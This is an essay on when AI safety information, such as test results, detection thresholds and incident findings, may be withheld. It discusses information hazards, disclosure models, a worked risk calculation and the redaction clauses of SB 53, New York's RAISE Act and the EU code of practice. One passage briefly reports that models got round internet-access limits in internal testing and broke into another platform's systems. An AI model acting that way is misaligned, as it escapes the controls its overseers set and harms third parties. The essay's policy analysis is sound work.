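# When withholding AI safety information is justified: defining harm, whose safety counts and who decides

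## What safety information is and what it means to withhold it

*Safety information* covers evaluation results, tests, detection rules and incident findings that bear on whether an AI system may cause harm. *Withholding* it means keeping it from some or all of the people who could use it. Companies that build AI systems, outside groups that test them and governments that oversee them all hold such information. They publish some of it, mostly in reports that accompany new models and in accounts of accidents. They share the rest with a few people or nobody, because they fear criminals would misuse it or because it would make them look bad.

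Suppose an evaluator tests a model a few weeks before its release and finds that it gives real help with a dangerous task in biology. The developer has to know, since only the developer can change the model. Deciding who else to tell is harder. A government agency might want to warn laboratories, and other developers may have the same weakness in their own models. The finding also matters to the product's future users and to people who will never use it but would suffer in an outbreak. Someone who wants to start an outbreak would be interested too, and could read anything the evaluator writes for the public.

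SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a mild version of this. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, got access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October 2026. It found that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only about 2% of a set of dangerous requests that earlier models had always refused. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI sent updated versions, which refused all of those requests even without the filters. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December. The versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the flaw was in a second layer of protection.

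That case was easy because a fix arrived within about a week. If the finding had concerned what the model knows, and there had been no quick fix, SecureBio would have had to choose between describing an unfixed weakness and keeping quiet while people used the product.

### Four kinds of safety information

An evaluation result shows how a model did on a test. In SecureBio's report, for example, a model scored about 61% on a set of hard virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The test itself consists of the questions, the answer key and the marking instructions, and a reader can know the score without seeing any of the questions.

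A detection rule is a pattern, threshold or classifier (a program that sorts text or behaviour into categories) that identifies misuse or dangerous behaviour. One example is the score above which a filter cuts off a conversation about pathogens. Incident guidance is what people learned from something that went wrong, in a form others can act on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A note telling other developers which of their own controls to check in light of that incident would be incident guidance.

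A test score gives an attacker a rough idea of where a model might be useful, while a threshold can show them how to stay below it.

### Ways of withholding it

An evaluator can withhold all of its findings either by publishing nothing or by publishing only the fact that an assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues warn that the second option can create a false sense of security, since readers may infer from the developer's willingness to be assessed that the assessment went well.

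Redaction removes part of a document before publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body of AI developers, recommends that reports on biological tests print one sample question with the hazardous detail, such as the name of the virus, removed. Readers find it much harder to allow for an omission when it isn't marked. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published reports of both kinds. Its report on an investigation at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, explains the significance of the redactions, although the terms allowed OpenAI to redact nearly any nonpublic information. Its wider *Frontier Risk Report* notes that some context is missing but doesn't mark each omission.

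Aggregation replaces details with a total or a grade, so the public learns that a model poses "high" risk but not which questions it answered correctly. Unusual cases tend to be lost. Charnock and colleagues describe the pressure to leave a near-miss out of a summary because it hurt no one, even when it exposed an important weakness.

Delay means withholding everything until a fix exists or a set period ends; the Frontier Model Forum gives twelve months as an example. The last method is release to a trusted network, a limited group of vetted people or bodies that receives information the public does not. The Forum has in mind government agencies, established researchers and other developers. The right audience for each kind of finding depends partly on the evaluation's results.

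Withholding information about a model is different from withholding the model itself, and a developer can do either without the other. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, only to eligible organisations through a trusted-access programme. Yet anyone can read OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers the newer model's biological and chemical evaluations and its safeguards. (A system card is a developer's public account of a model's tests and protections.) A developer can also put a model on general sale while keeping its test results inside the company. An argument for restricting a model therefore does not carry over to restricting its test results.

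Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a similar distinction with an example from medicine. Drug companies keep their synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on adverse events. The information outsiders need to judge a drug's safety is mostly different from the information they would need to make it. The two are harder to separate for AI, because a thorough account of how a model failed can also show readers how to make it fail again.

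### Information hazards

The usual term for the danger in publishing is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An exaggerated claim that a model is safe may do a great deal of damage, but it is not an information hazard because it isn't true.

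Some of Bostrom's types describe the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific data that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could make a bomb may be all a capable team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an idea or weakness that harmful actors would otherwise have overlooked, even if the facts are already public. Bostrom reasons that adversaries have countless possible ways to do harm and must search widely for the effective ones, so a document that narrows the search helps them. This weakens the argument that information is safe to publish because it is already online.

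There is some historical evidence for attention hazard. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme. But concealment can draw attention too. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Attention hazard is therefore awkward to use in an argument, because almost any publication or visible attempt at secrecy might cause it, and someone who invokes it can rarely be shown to be wrong.

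Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who means us harm, an intellectual property hazard lets a rival firm obtain a company's secrets, and an embarrassment hazard damages a reputation through disclosure. This definition is broad enough to include information that might earn a developer a bad headline, so calling something an information hazard does very little to settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom expressly leaves aside how common or serious the harms are. The paper's closing discussion adds that often "the best response is no response", and that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

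### The case for publishing by default

Outsiders can catch mistakes. In 2025 a group called Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI language models or the internet alone. Overall success rates did not differ significantly, and some readers concluded that hands-on skill was the real barrier to misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original count had credited 56 people in the AI group with getting through a planning step. By the new count only 29 had worked from a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 finished the task. That puts the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41%, where the earlier count implied about 21%. Much of the failure, it seems, came from bad advice of a kind that 2026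 models no longer give. The reassuring reading of the trial now looks a good deal weaker, and nobody could have found that out from the headline result. (The recheck needed the records. That is a reason for somebody outside to have them, though perhaps not for everybody to.)

Access to a developer's internal information also helps evaluators in smaller ways. A model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may only have been instructed not to answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that evaluators can tell which if they can see how the developer has set the model up.

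Defenders need information too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on computer security, where relying on attackers' ignorance of a flaw has a poor record and coordinated disclosure (telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public) has made systems safer. Other developers can also learn from a competitor's problems without repeating them. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, compare this with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information because an accident hurts the whole industry.

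Publication also lets the public hold developers to account, though I would not lean on that alone.

 

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress. Transparency does allow journalists, researchers and officials to ask further questions. A developer that says its model is safe enough to release is asking for trust. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that if researchers cannot share their evidence even in confidence, the claim may stay in the paper but should no longer count as strong scientific support.

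Current practice falls well short of openness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological evaluations, because published reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the testing. In a small pilot with a single coder, Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and, strikingly, found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

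The default determines who must justify their choice. If publication is the default, whoever wants to withhold information must give a reason. The Frontier Model Forum instead puts the burden on whoever wants to share it, saying that information should spread further only when there is high confidence that this will create no information or attention hazard. Taken literally, that rule would stop nearly everything, because nobody could be highly confident that a report won't draw anyone's attention to anything. The Forum does not take it literally, since its list of things to publish includes general methods, headline findings and the limits of the study. The two defaults give the same answer for most documents, but they differ when nobody yet knows how dangerous a finding is.

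### Two errors

Publishing safety information that should have been withheld is a permanent error. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* notes that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a hazard, and at one point it deliberately omits citations because every link to a public hazard makes it a little easier to find. A wrongly withheld document can still be published later. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating the danger is usually worse than overestimating it.

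Their best example complicates the advice. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known countermeasure. This seemingly responsible decision sharply limited the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure or check the finding. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and showed that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had helped hide a mistake that was discovered only because other people received the material.

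This second error is harder to notice because the people best placed to spot it don't have the information. The harm lies in what doesn't happen, such as a defence that nobody builds or a question that no journalist thinks to ask. The first error can also be hard to see, since attackers seldom credit their sources, but critics can at least examine the published document. Incentives can make the second error more likely. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that, without some protection from liability, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

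As a partial remedy, Navaie proposes that whoever restricts material publish a short log entry giving the kind of material, the level of restriction, the people who approved it and a date for reviewing the decision. Without such a record, Navaie warns, an exception for hazardous information can become cover for selective opacity. The entry would reveal nothing about the contents, though by Bostrom's reasoning even a notice that something is missing may attract curious people. That risk seems worth taking in most cases, because an outsider who knows that a document exists can at least dispute the decision to withhold it.

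Disputes over withholding safety information come down to three questions. The first is what harm publication would make possible beyond what people could already do with information available elsewhere. The second is who would suffer that harm, and who is at risk if the information stays hidden. The third is who should decide, since the person holding the document often has a stake in the answer.

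## How to judge whether publishing would cause harm

Someone could misuse almost any piece of safety information, so showing that misuse is possible settles very little. A proper harm test has five parts:

1. Name who could misuse the information, and how. This is the threat model.
2. Work out what those people would gain that they couldn't get elsewhere. The harm that follows from this gain is the marginal harm.
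3. Estimate how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and whether anyone could reverse it.
4. Estimate what defenders would gain, including anyone who could fix the weakness or watch for an attack.
5. Compare full publication with redaction, delay and release to a trusted network, as well as with silence.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) shows researchers working through most of this in practice. They measured how material on public websites ends up cited in AI search results, and their findings on which sites work best would interest anyone who wants to manipulate those results. They published the measurements anyway, reasoning that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, that defenders need the figures to set priorities, and that nobody could otherwise judge how serious the problem is. They withheld the templates for generating posts. The three reasons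 don't fully address the risk that free research will help a would-be manipulator who can't afford a commercial service or hasn't heard of one. Withholding the templates reduces that risk, since beginners would need them most.

Estimating harm requires a scenario. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) borrows a definition from safety engineering in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. "Criminals might misuse this report" is too vague to assign a likelihood to, but people can debate how likely it is that "a small criminal group uses this report to get past one company's filter within six months." Multiplying likelihood by severity gives expected harm, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends as the basic measure for misuse. A recoverable loss and a permanent one can have the same expected harm, so reversibility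 needs a separate judgement.

### Swire's model

The American law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, set two clichés against each other. Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military tradition holds that loose lips sink ships. In Swire's model each is right under certain conditions. Disclosure may help attackers by tipping them off to a weakness they would have missed. It may help defenders by teaching them a fix or by alerting more of them to the problem. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists the four paradigms that result:

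| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
| Much help to attackers | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell chosen defenders |

Swire also explains why computing so often favours disclosure. A hidden defence works best against a first attack, and soldiers who walk into a concealed minefield have few chances to try again. A hacker can probe a firewall or a copy of mass-market software thousands of times with almost no effort and learn something each time, so the defence doesn't stay secret for long. AI presents both situations. Anyone with an account can try one phrasing after another on a chatbot's filter. Someone planning a biological attack can't rehearse it so easily, so keeping one necessary step secret may remain effective for much longer.

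The case for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, leads to better-designed defences and spreads those defences to other people. Swire expects at least one of these assumptions to fail quite often. Secrecy works best when defenders can recognise one another and somebody has the authority to put a fix in place. If a system has many users, with nobody in charge of them and no private channel that reaches only the friendly ones, disclosure works best. By that reasoning, a private warning suits a flaw in a model that one company runs on its own servers. A flaw in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is harder to handle because any notice that reaches all its users will also reach attackers.

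The model ranks each effect as high or low and uses no numbers. Adam Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that one of its variables, how much an attacker learns from each attempt, is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. Defenders who guess too low assume that attackers will need weeks, and then make bad decisions. Swire conceded that the estimate is often hard. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security because people know whether someone stole their chair today but may not know whether someone hacked their computer. This affects the point about repeated attacks, since only the attackers learn from attempts that defenders can't see.

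### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks these two effects into smaller parts. The first on the attackers' side is *counterfactual possession*, meaning that the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply the knowledge. Some documents contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further expertise. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, as when the design of a detection system shows them how to avoid it.

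Defenders, too, may already know about a weakness or be unable to act on what they read. Their gain also depends on how many more people start work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Spreading a solution is easier for a website, whose owner can change the code once for everybody, than for the locks on thousands of buildings, which take thousands of decisions to replace.

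Publication therefore helps some people much more than others. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that range depends on what is published. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that had just missed it, working code helps weaker groups, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train their own. This is a good practical reason for redaction, because removing the code can protect against weaker groups while leaving the insight for others to check.

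In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) quantifies the same idea for the release of whole models. Suppose a group finds its own substitute for a restricted model at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the fraction of the model's usefulness that release would add for the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so after one year release would add about 39% of the model's full usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Opportunists with no other route would gain nearly all of it. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, since release after one year would then add 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders. Withholding a model delays the groups that have no alternative, which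 may be amateur criminals or the IT departments of small hospitals.

### Whether the lessons of software security carry over

Early debate about publishing AI research used terms from software security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 text generator in 2019, it described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides applied ideas from software too readily. Engineers can often patch software within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Fixes are harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge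 doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. In one case criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Detection helps only partly. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that once a detector had filtered its output, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so finding that publication would worsen security doesn't by itself settle whether to publish.

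They were writing about AI research in general, and safety information is more mixed. The weak refusals that SecureBio found were similar to a software flaw, since one company could fix them for everybody. Dangerous knowledge in a model has no such patch, especially once people have downloaded the model. Disclosing software flaws has also become riskier. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reports that AI has made it much cheaper to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks, and that the time between the release of a fix and someone else reconstructing the flaw is shrinking quickly. A patch can therefore alert attackers to a flaw before slower users have installed it.

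### Marginal harm compared with what?

Every version of the test depends on what attackers could do without the publication. AI developers make a similar comparison when they assess their models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define marginal risk as the difference in risk from some baseline and consider it a generally sensible measure. Total risk is harder to estimate than a difference because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin. But the baseline could be human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models as a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still reports that marginal risk is used inconsistently and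 that there is no shared baseline.

The choice matters because small additions accumulate. Suppose ten evaluators each publish a detail that takes an attacker a tenth of the way to an attack. Each can truthfully call their addition small, and the tenth can add that nine tenths of the material was already public. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem for models. If each developer compares its model with the riskiest ones already available, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the risk isn't small anyway. Far more people publish research, so each person's share can be tiny, which makes the accumulation harder to notice.

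Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers contain most of it, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This guards against many small disclosures adding up, but it would also lead an evaluator to keep a useful warning from defenders, for no gain, when every serious attacker already knows the finding. It seems better to use two baselines. The right one for a decision about a single document is what attackers have today. Comparison with a fixed date in the past, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls a static historical standard, can show whether everyone's decisions together are creating a danger.

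Attention hazards complicate either baseline, because an attacker may not know about information that is already available. According to Williams and colleagues, a competitor's riskier model makes a company's safeguards redundant only if bad actors know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The same conditions apply to documents. An attacker who finds an obscure paper may not understand it, or may need a second document to make sense of it.

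### A worked example

An invented case shows how the parts of the test work together. An evaluator finds a weakness in a widely used AI system and considers the next 24 months. If the evaluator keeps quiet, nobody fixes the weakness, and the chance of an attack is 0.2% a month. If the evaluator publishes, the chance rises to 1% a month until defenders fix the weakness, then falls to 0.05%. The evaluator could also tell defenders first, which would keep the chance at 0.2% a month during the three months they need to fix it.

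| Choice | Sum over 24 months | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 24 × 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Publish, fix in 3 months | 3 × 1% + 21 × 0.05% | 4.05% |
| Publish, fix in 6 months | 6 × 1% + 18 × 0.05% | 6.9% |
| Tell defenders first, fix in 3 months | 3 × 0.2% + 21 × 0.05% | 1.65% |

These totals are sums of small probabilities. Calculating the exact chance of at least one attack would lower each total by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

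Publishing is better than silence if the fix takes three months, but worse if it takes six. The break-even point is about 3.8 months, which is 24 months × 0.15 ÷ 0.95. Here, 0.15 is the monthly chance under silence minus the chance after a fix, and 0.95 is the chance after publication minus the chance after a fix.

The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. If publication raised the monthly chance to only 0.5%, defenders would have eight months to produce a fix. At 2% they would have less than two. If attackers were less likely to find the weakness on their own, say 0.1% a month, defenders would have only about 1.3 months. With the original rates over 48 months, they would have 7.6 months, because the fix would reduce the risk for longer. If the fix only brought the risk back down to 0.2% a month, publishing could never be safer than withholding. The evaluator should therefore focus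 on estimating how much publication would speed attackers up and how soon a working fix would reach the people who need it.

Telling defenders first is much better here. The private fix could take 19 months before the total matched that of publication with a three-month fix. Defenders who feel no public pressure may do nothing, which would leave the full 4.8%. On these figures, though, immediate publication with a three-month fix would be better only if the chance of their doing nothing exceeded about 76%. Coordinated disclosure reduces that chance by adding a deadline.

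The private route also depends on the group keeping a secret. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on sharing among government AI safety institutes, warns that leaked evaluation methods could help malicious actors bring out the capabilities the tests are meant to expose. The private route also depends on defenders moving faster than attackers. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy a protection and attackers take three months to find an attack on their own. A one-year head start then works only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do barely better.

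There is some evidence about the inputs, at least for software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and raised the risk of a first attack, but the total volume of attacks didn't change. That supports a higher monthly figure soon after publication, though the unchanged total suggests some of the early attacks would otherwise have come later.

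The example also treats every attack as equally damaging. If a public warning let people prepare and halved the damage, the six-month case would count as 3.45% instead of 6.9%, and publishing would be less harmful than staying silent.

### Objections to the test

Critics can fairly call all these numbers guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that partly addresses this objection. Experts estimate each step of a scenario, first without AI and then with it, giving both a best figure and their uncertainty about it. A simulation then draws from those estimates many times to produce a range for the total risk. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the method can't correct their estimates if they are poorly informed.

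Commey's results show how much a conclusion can depend on the analyst's assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, keeping a model under controlled access came out best 18.3% of the time. That figure fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them. These percentages are not the probability that a policy is right. Rough numbers still help show which conclusions are fragile, and they make mistakes easier for others to find than unwritten guesses do. In the invented case, a difference of a few months in the timing of the fix can change the choice between publishing and silence, whereas telling defenders first remains the best option even if the estimates are far off.

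Expected harm is even harder to estimate for rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people comes to 100 expected deaths. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the figure is 1,000. We are unlikely to find evidence about a particular publication that shows which probability is right, yet the difference could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Navaie argues that average outcomes are a poor guide when the worst cases are this extreme.

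High stakes don't automatically favour secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe note that greater potential harm amplifies the security effects of disclosure in both directions. If an attack would be a hundred times worse, preventing it is worth a hundred times more, so the break-even point in the example stays at 3.8 months. Severity can change the result when it differs between the options, for instance if publication enables a worse kind of attack than silence leaves open. An assessment should give the result with and without the catastrophic scenario. If the result depends on that scenario, the debate should be about whether it has a believable mechanism and whether silence could also lead to catastrophe.

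The last objection is that "someone might misuse it" can justify any amount of secrecy. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, describe this happening in the United States after the September 2001 attacks. In March 2002 the White House chief of staff told agencies to withhold information whenever they had a legal basis to. Officials came to use over a hundred categories of "sensitive but unclassified" information. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 homeland security officials and industry staff, 67% said the use of such labels had grown since 2000, and only five people said it had fallen.

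Shapiro and Siegel call the argument from possible misuse incomplete because it leaves out what society gains from publication. Government reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants could have interested terrorists, but they also helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter security standards. They also criticise an otherwise excellent study of public map data for giving officials clear questions about the data's value to attackers but no similar questions about its value to everyone else. A checklist like that will tend to produce secrecy even if everyone fills it in honestly. The harm test can fail in the same way if people examine how publishing helps defenders in much less detail than how it helps attackers.

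### The burden of proof

Two American laws cited as precedents in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) differ on whether release or secrecy has to be justified. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, so anyone who wants to release it has to make the case. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications that bear on national security, which puts the burden on whoever wants secrecy. Secrecy by default suits a narrow subject with one obvious and terrible use, but AI safety information is much broader.

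Navaie holds that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the possible failure. Supporters of precaution can cite this principle, but it doesn't show that secrecy is the cautious choice. It concerns claims that AI systems are safe, and Navaie also asks for full transparency of methods. Withholding a bad test result can leave a false safety claim uncorrected, even though that claim also needed strong evidence.

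The amount of proof needed to justify withholding information depends on the stakes. Let B be the expected harm from silence, and H the harm from publication if attackers use the information. Withholding does less expected harm when the probability of misuse exceeds B ÷ H. If H is twice B, the person who wants to withhold must show that misuse is more likely than not. If H is a hundred times B, any probability above 1% is enough. Two people can therefore agree on how likely misuse is but disagree about publishing because they assume different values of B ÷ H. Those who ask for secrecy on slight evidence should have to defend the ratio they assume.

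For most safety information, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to withhold it. They should be able to identify the attackers, point to the passage that would help them, explain why the attackers don't already have that information, and show why cutting or delaying the passage wouldn't be enough. Because proof of an actual attack would come too late, defenders of publication should accept a specific and plausible route to harm backed by evidence that others can check, such as a safe trial in which people as skilled as those attackers got further with the material than without it.

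If the harm could be mass death, the burden of proof should shift to the publisher. The publisher should show either that the relevant attackers already have the material in usable form, or that defenders need it and can act on it before attackers do. Showing that it is somewhere on the internet isn't enough. People who favor precaution should say in advance what evidence would satisfy them, such as a fix that has already reached those at risk. If no evidence would, they should argue openly for a ban, since that is what they are asking for.

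Many findings will meet neither standard. For these, it is sensible to publish the parts whose release nobody disputes, withhold the rest until a fixed date, and look for the missing evidence in the meantime. Anyone who wants to keep withholding material after that date should have to make the case again.

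## Separating harm from embarrassment and commercial cost

People who have to justify withholding a bad result usually have several reasons for wanting to withhold it. Suppose a developer's new model gives dangerous help with chemistry. Attackers could use a detailed account of the failure, press coverage would embarrass the developer, and it would lose money as some customers switched to a rival. A single paragraph of the test report could have all three effects, and the people deciding what to do with it may not know which one influenced them most.

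Outsiders know even less, since they see only a gap in a document or no document at all. In many industries they could still make a fair guess at the reason. A carmaker that hides a bad crash test can't easily cite misuse, because hardly anyone could use the result to hurt people. But a bad result from a dangerous capability evaluation (a test of whether a model can help with serious harm) is often hazardous and embarrassing for the same reason, so we'd expect secrecy both from a careful company and from one worried only about headlines.

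Suppose a company gets 100 bad results, and 20 of them contain details that would help an attacker. It withholds those 20 and another 40 that would merely look bad, citing safety each time. Only a third of those explanations are true, and outsiders can't tell which. Companies that withhold only hazardous details attract the same suspicion, so they would benefit from rules that require every company to separate safety from its other reasons for withholding.

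Commercial cost deserves more sympathy than embarrassment. A developer may have spent heavily on a training method that rivals could copy from a thorough report, and fewer companies would pay for such work if they had to give it away. Embarrassment often makes publication more useful, because it gives the developer a reason to do better next time.

### What the rules allow

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) forbids American officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency", or to restrain competition. The White House's classification order of April 1982 contained almost the same ban. The 2009 order is still in force, and a notice issued on 17 August 2026 by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees classification, cites it as the current authority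 for appeals.

The ban depends on an official's purpose, which is hard to prove. An official who would find a report embarrassing but can also point to real damage to national security seems to be within the rules. The ban includes no guidance on mixed motives.

Other parts of Obama's order are easier to check because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and must normally mark the document with their own name or identifier and a short reason for classifying it. If the classified material is a small part of a document, the official should put it in a separate addendum whenever practical. People authorised to hold the information can challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, and agencies must protect them from retribution.

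The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't apply to a test result that a company keeps to itself. It also covers only classification, so officials could still use the "sensitive but unclassified" labels whose spread Shapiro and Siegel described.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, does apply to companies. It covers frontier developers, which it defines as those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it doesn't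 list embarrassment as a reason.

A developer that redacts information must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The redaction clause doesn't require the developer to send that information to anyone, so the stored copy is mainly useful if a dispute arises later.

SB 53 lets a developer withhold information to protect a trade secret without showing that publication would endanger anybody. The law's definitions don't include "trade secret", but in general the term means information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A training method can easily qualify, but a poor test score seems a bad fit, since the damage comes from customers learning about it and not from rivals using it. That is an inference from the wording, and a company's lawyers might well argue otherwise.

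Summaries may be a bigger loophole than trade secrets. A developer can leave an awkward finding out of a summary without blacking out any text, so there is arguably no redaction to describe or justify. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that reported reassuring results and omitted an alarming one might break that rule, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

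New York has adopted almost the same redaction clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) revises the state's RAISE Act and has the same grounds for redaction, duty to describe and justify redactions, and five-year period. The governor signed the revision on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

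The earlier version of the act had looser grounds for redaction but a longer retention period. According to JD Supra, a legal publishing site, one ground for redaction was preventing the release of "confidential information", which might have covered almost anything a company marked as confidential. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that developers had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. Under the New York State Senate text, the state office in charge can also consider further publication requirements. Large developers that fail to publish a compliant document face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

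In the European Union, the regulator gets more information and the public, in some respects, gets less. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They also send the Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

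Companies may remove material from the public summaries to avoid undermining their safeguards or to protect "sensitive commercial information". The glossary in the European Commission text doesn't define that phrase, which sounds wider than "trade secrets". A company could argue that any test score likely to cost it sales is commercially sensitive. The summary must still contain a high-level description of the risk assessment results, so the company couldn't leave the results out entirely. But the measure on public summaries doesn't require the company to mark what it removed or explain why, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

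Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported a cross-party protest by European lawmakers at the "last-minute removal" of public transparency from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Two days earlier, campaigners and academics had asked for more public access, particularly to companies' risk-management documents, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). By contrast, Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quotes a trade association that found the final text too prescriptive.

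The European Commission text is stricter about findings by independent outside evaluators. A company must publish a disclosure procedure for these findings, and it can't delay or block their publication for more than 30 business days after learning of them. It can take longer only when exceptionally necessary. The text gives the example of a disclosure that would materially increase systemic risk, and doesn't mention lost sales.

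| | Danger to security or the public | Commercial secrecy | Embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
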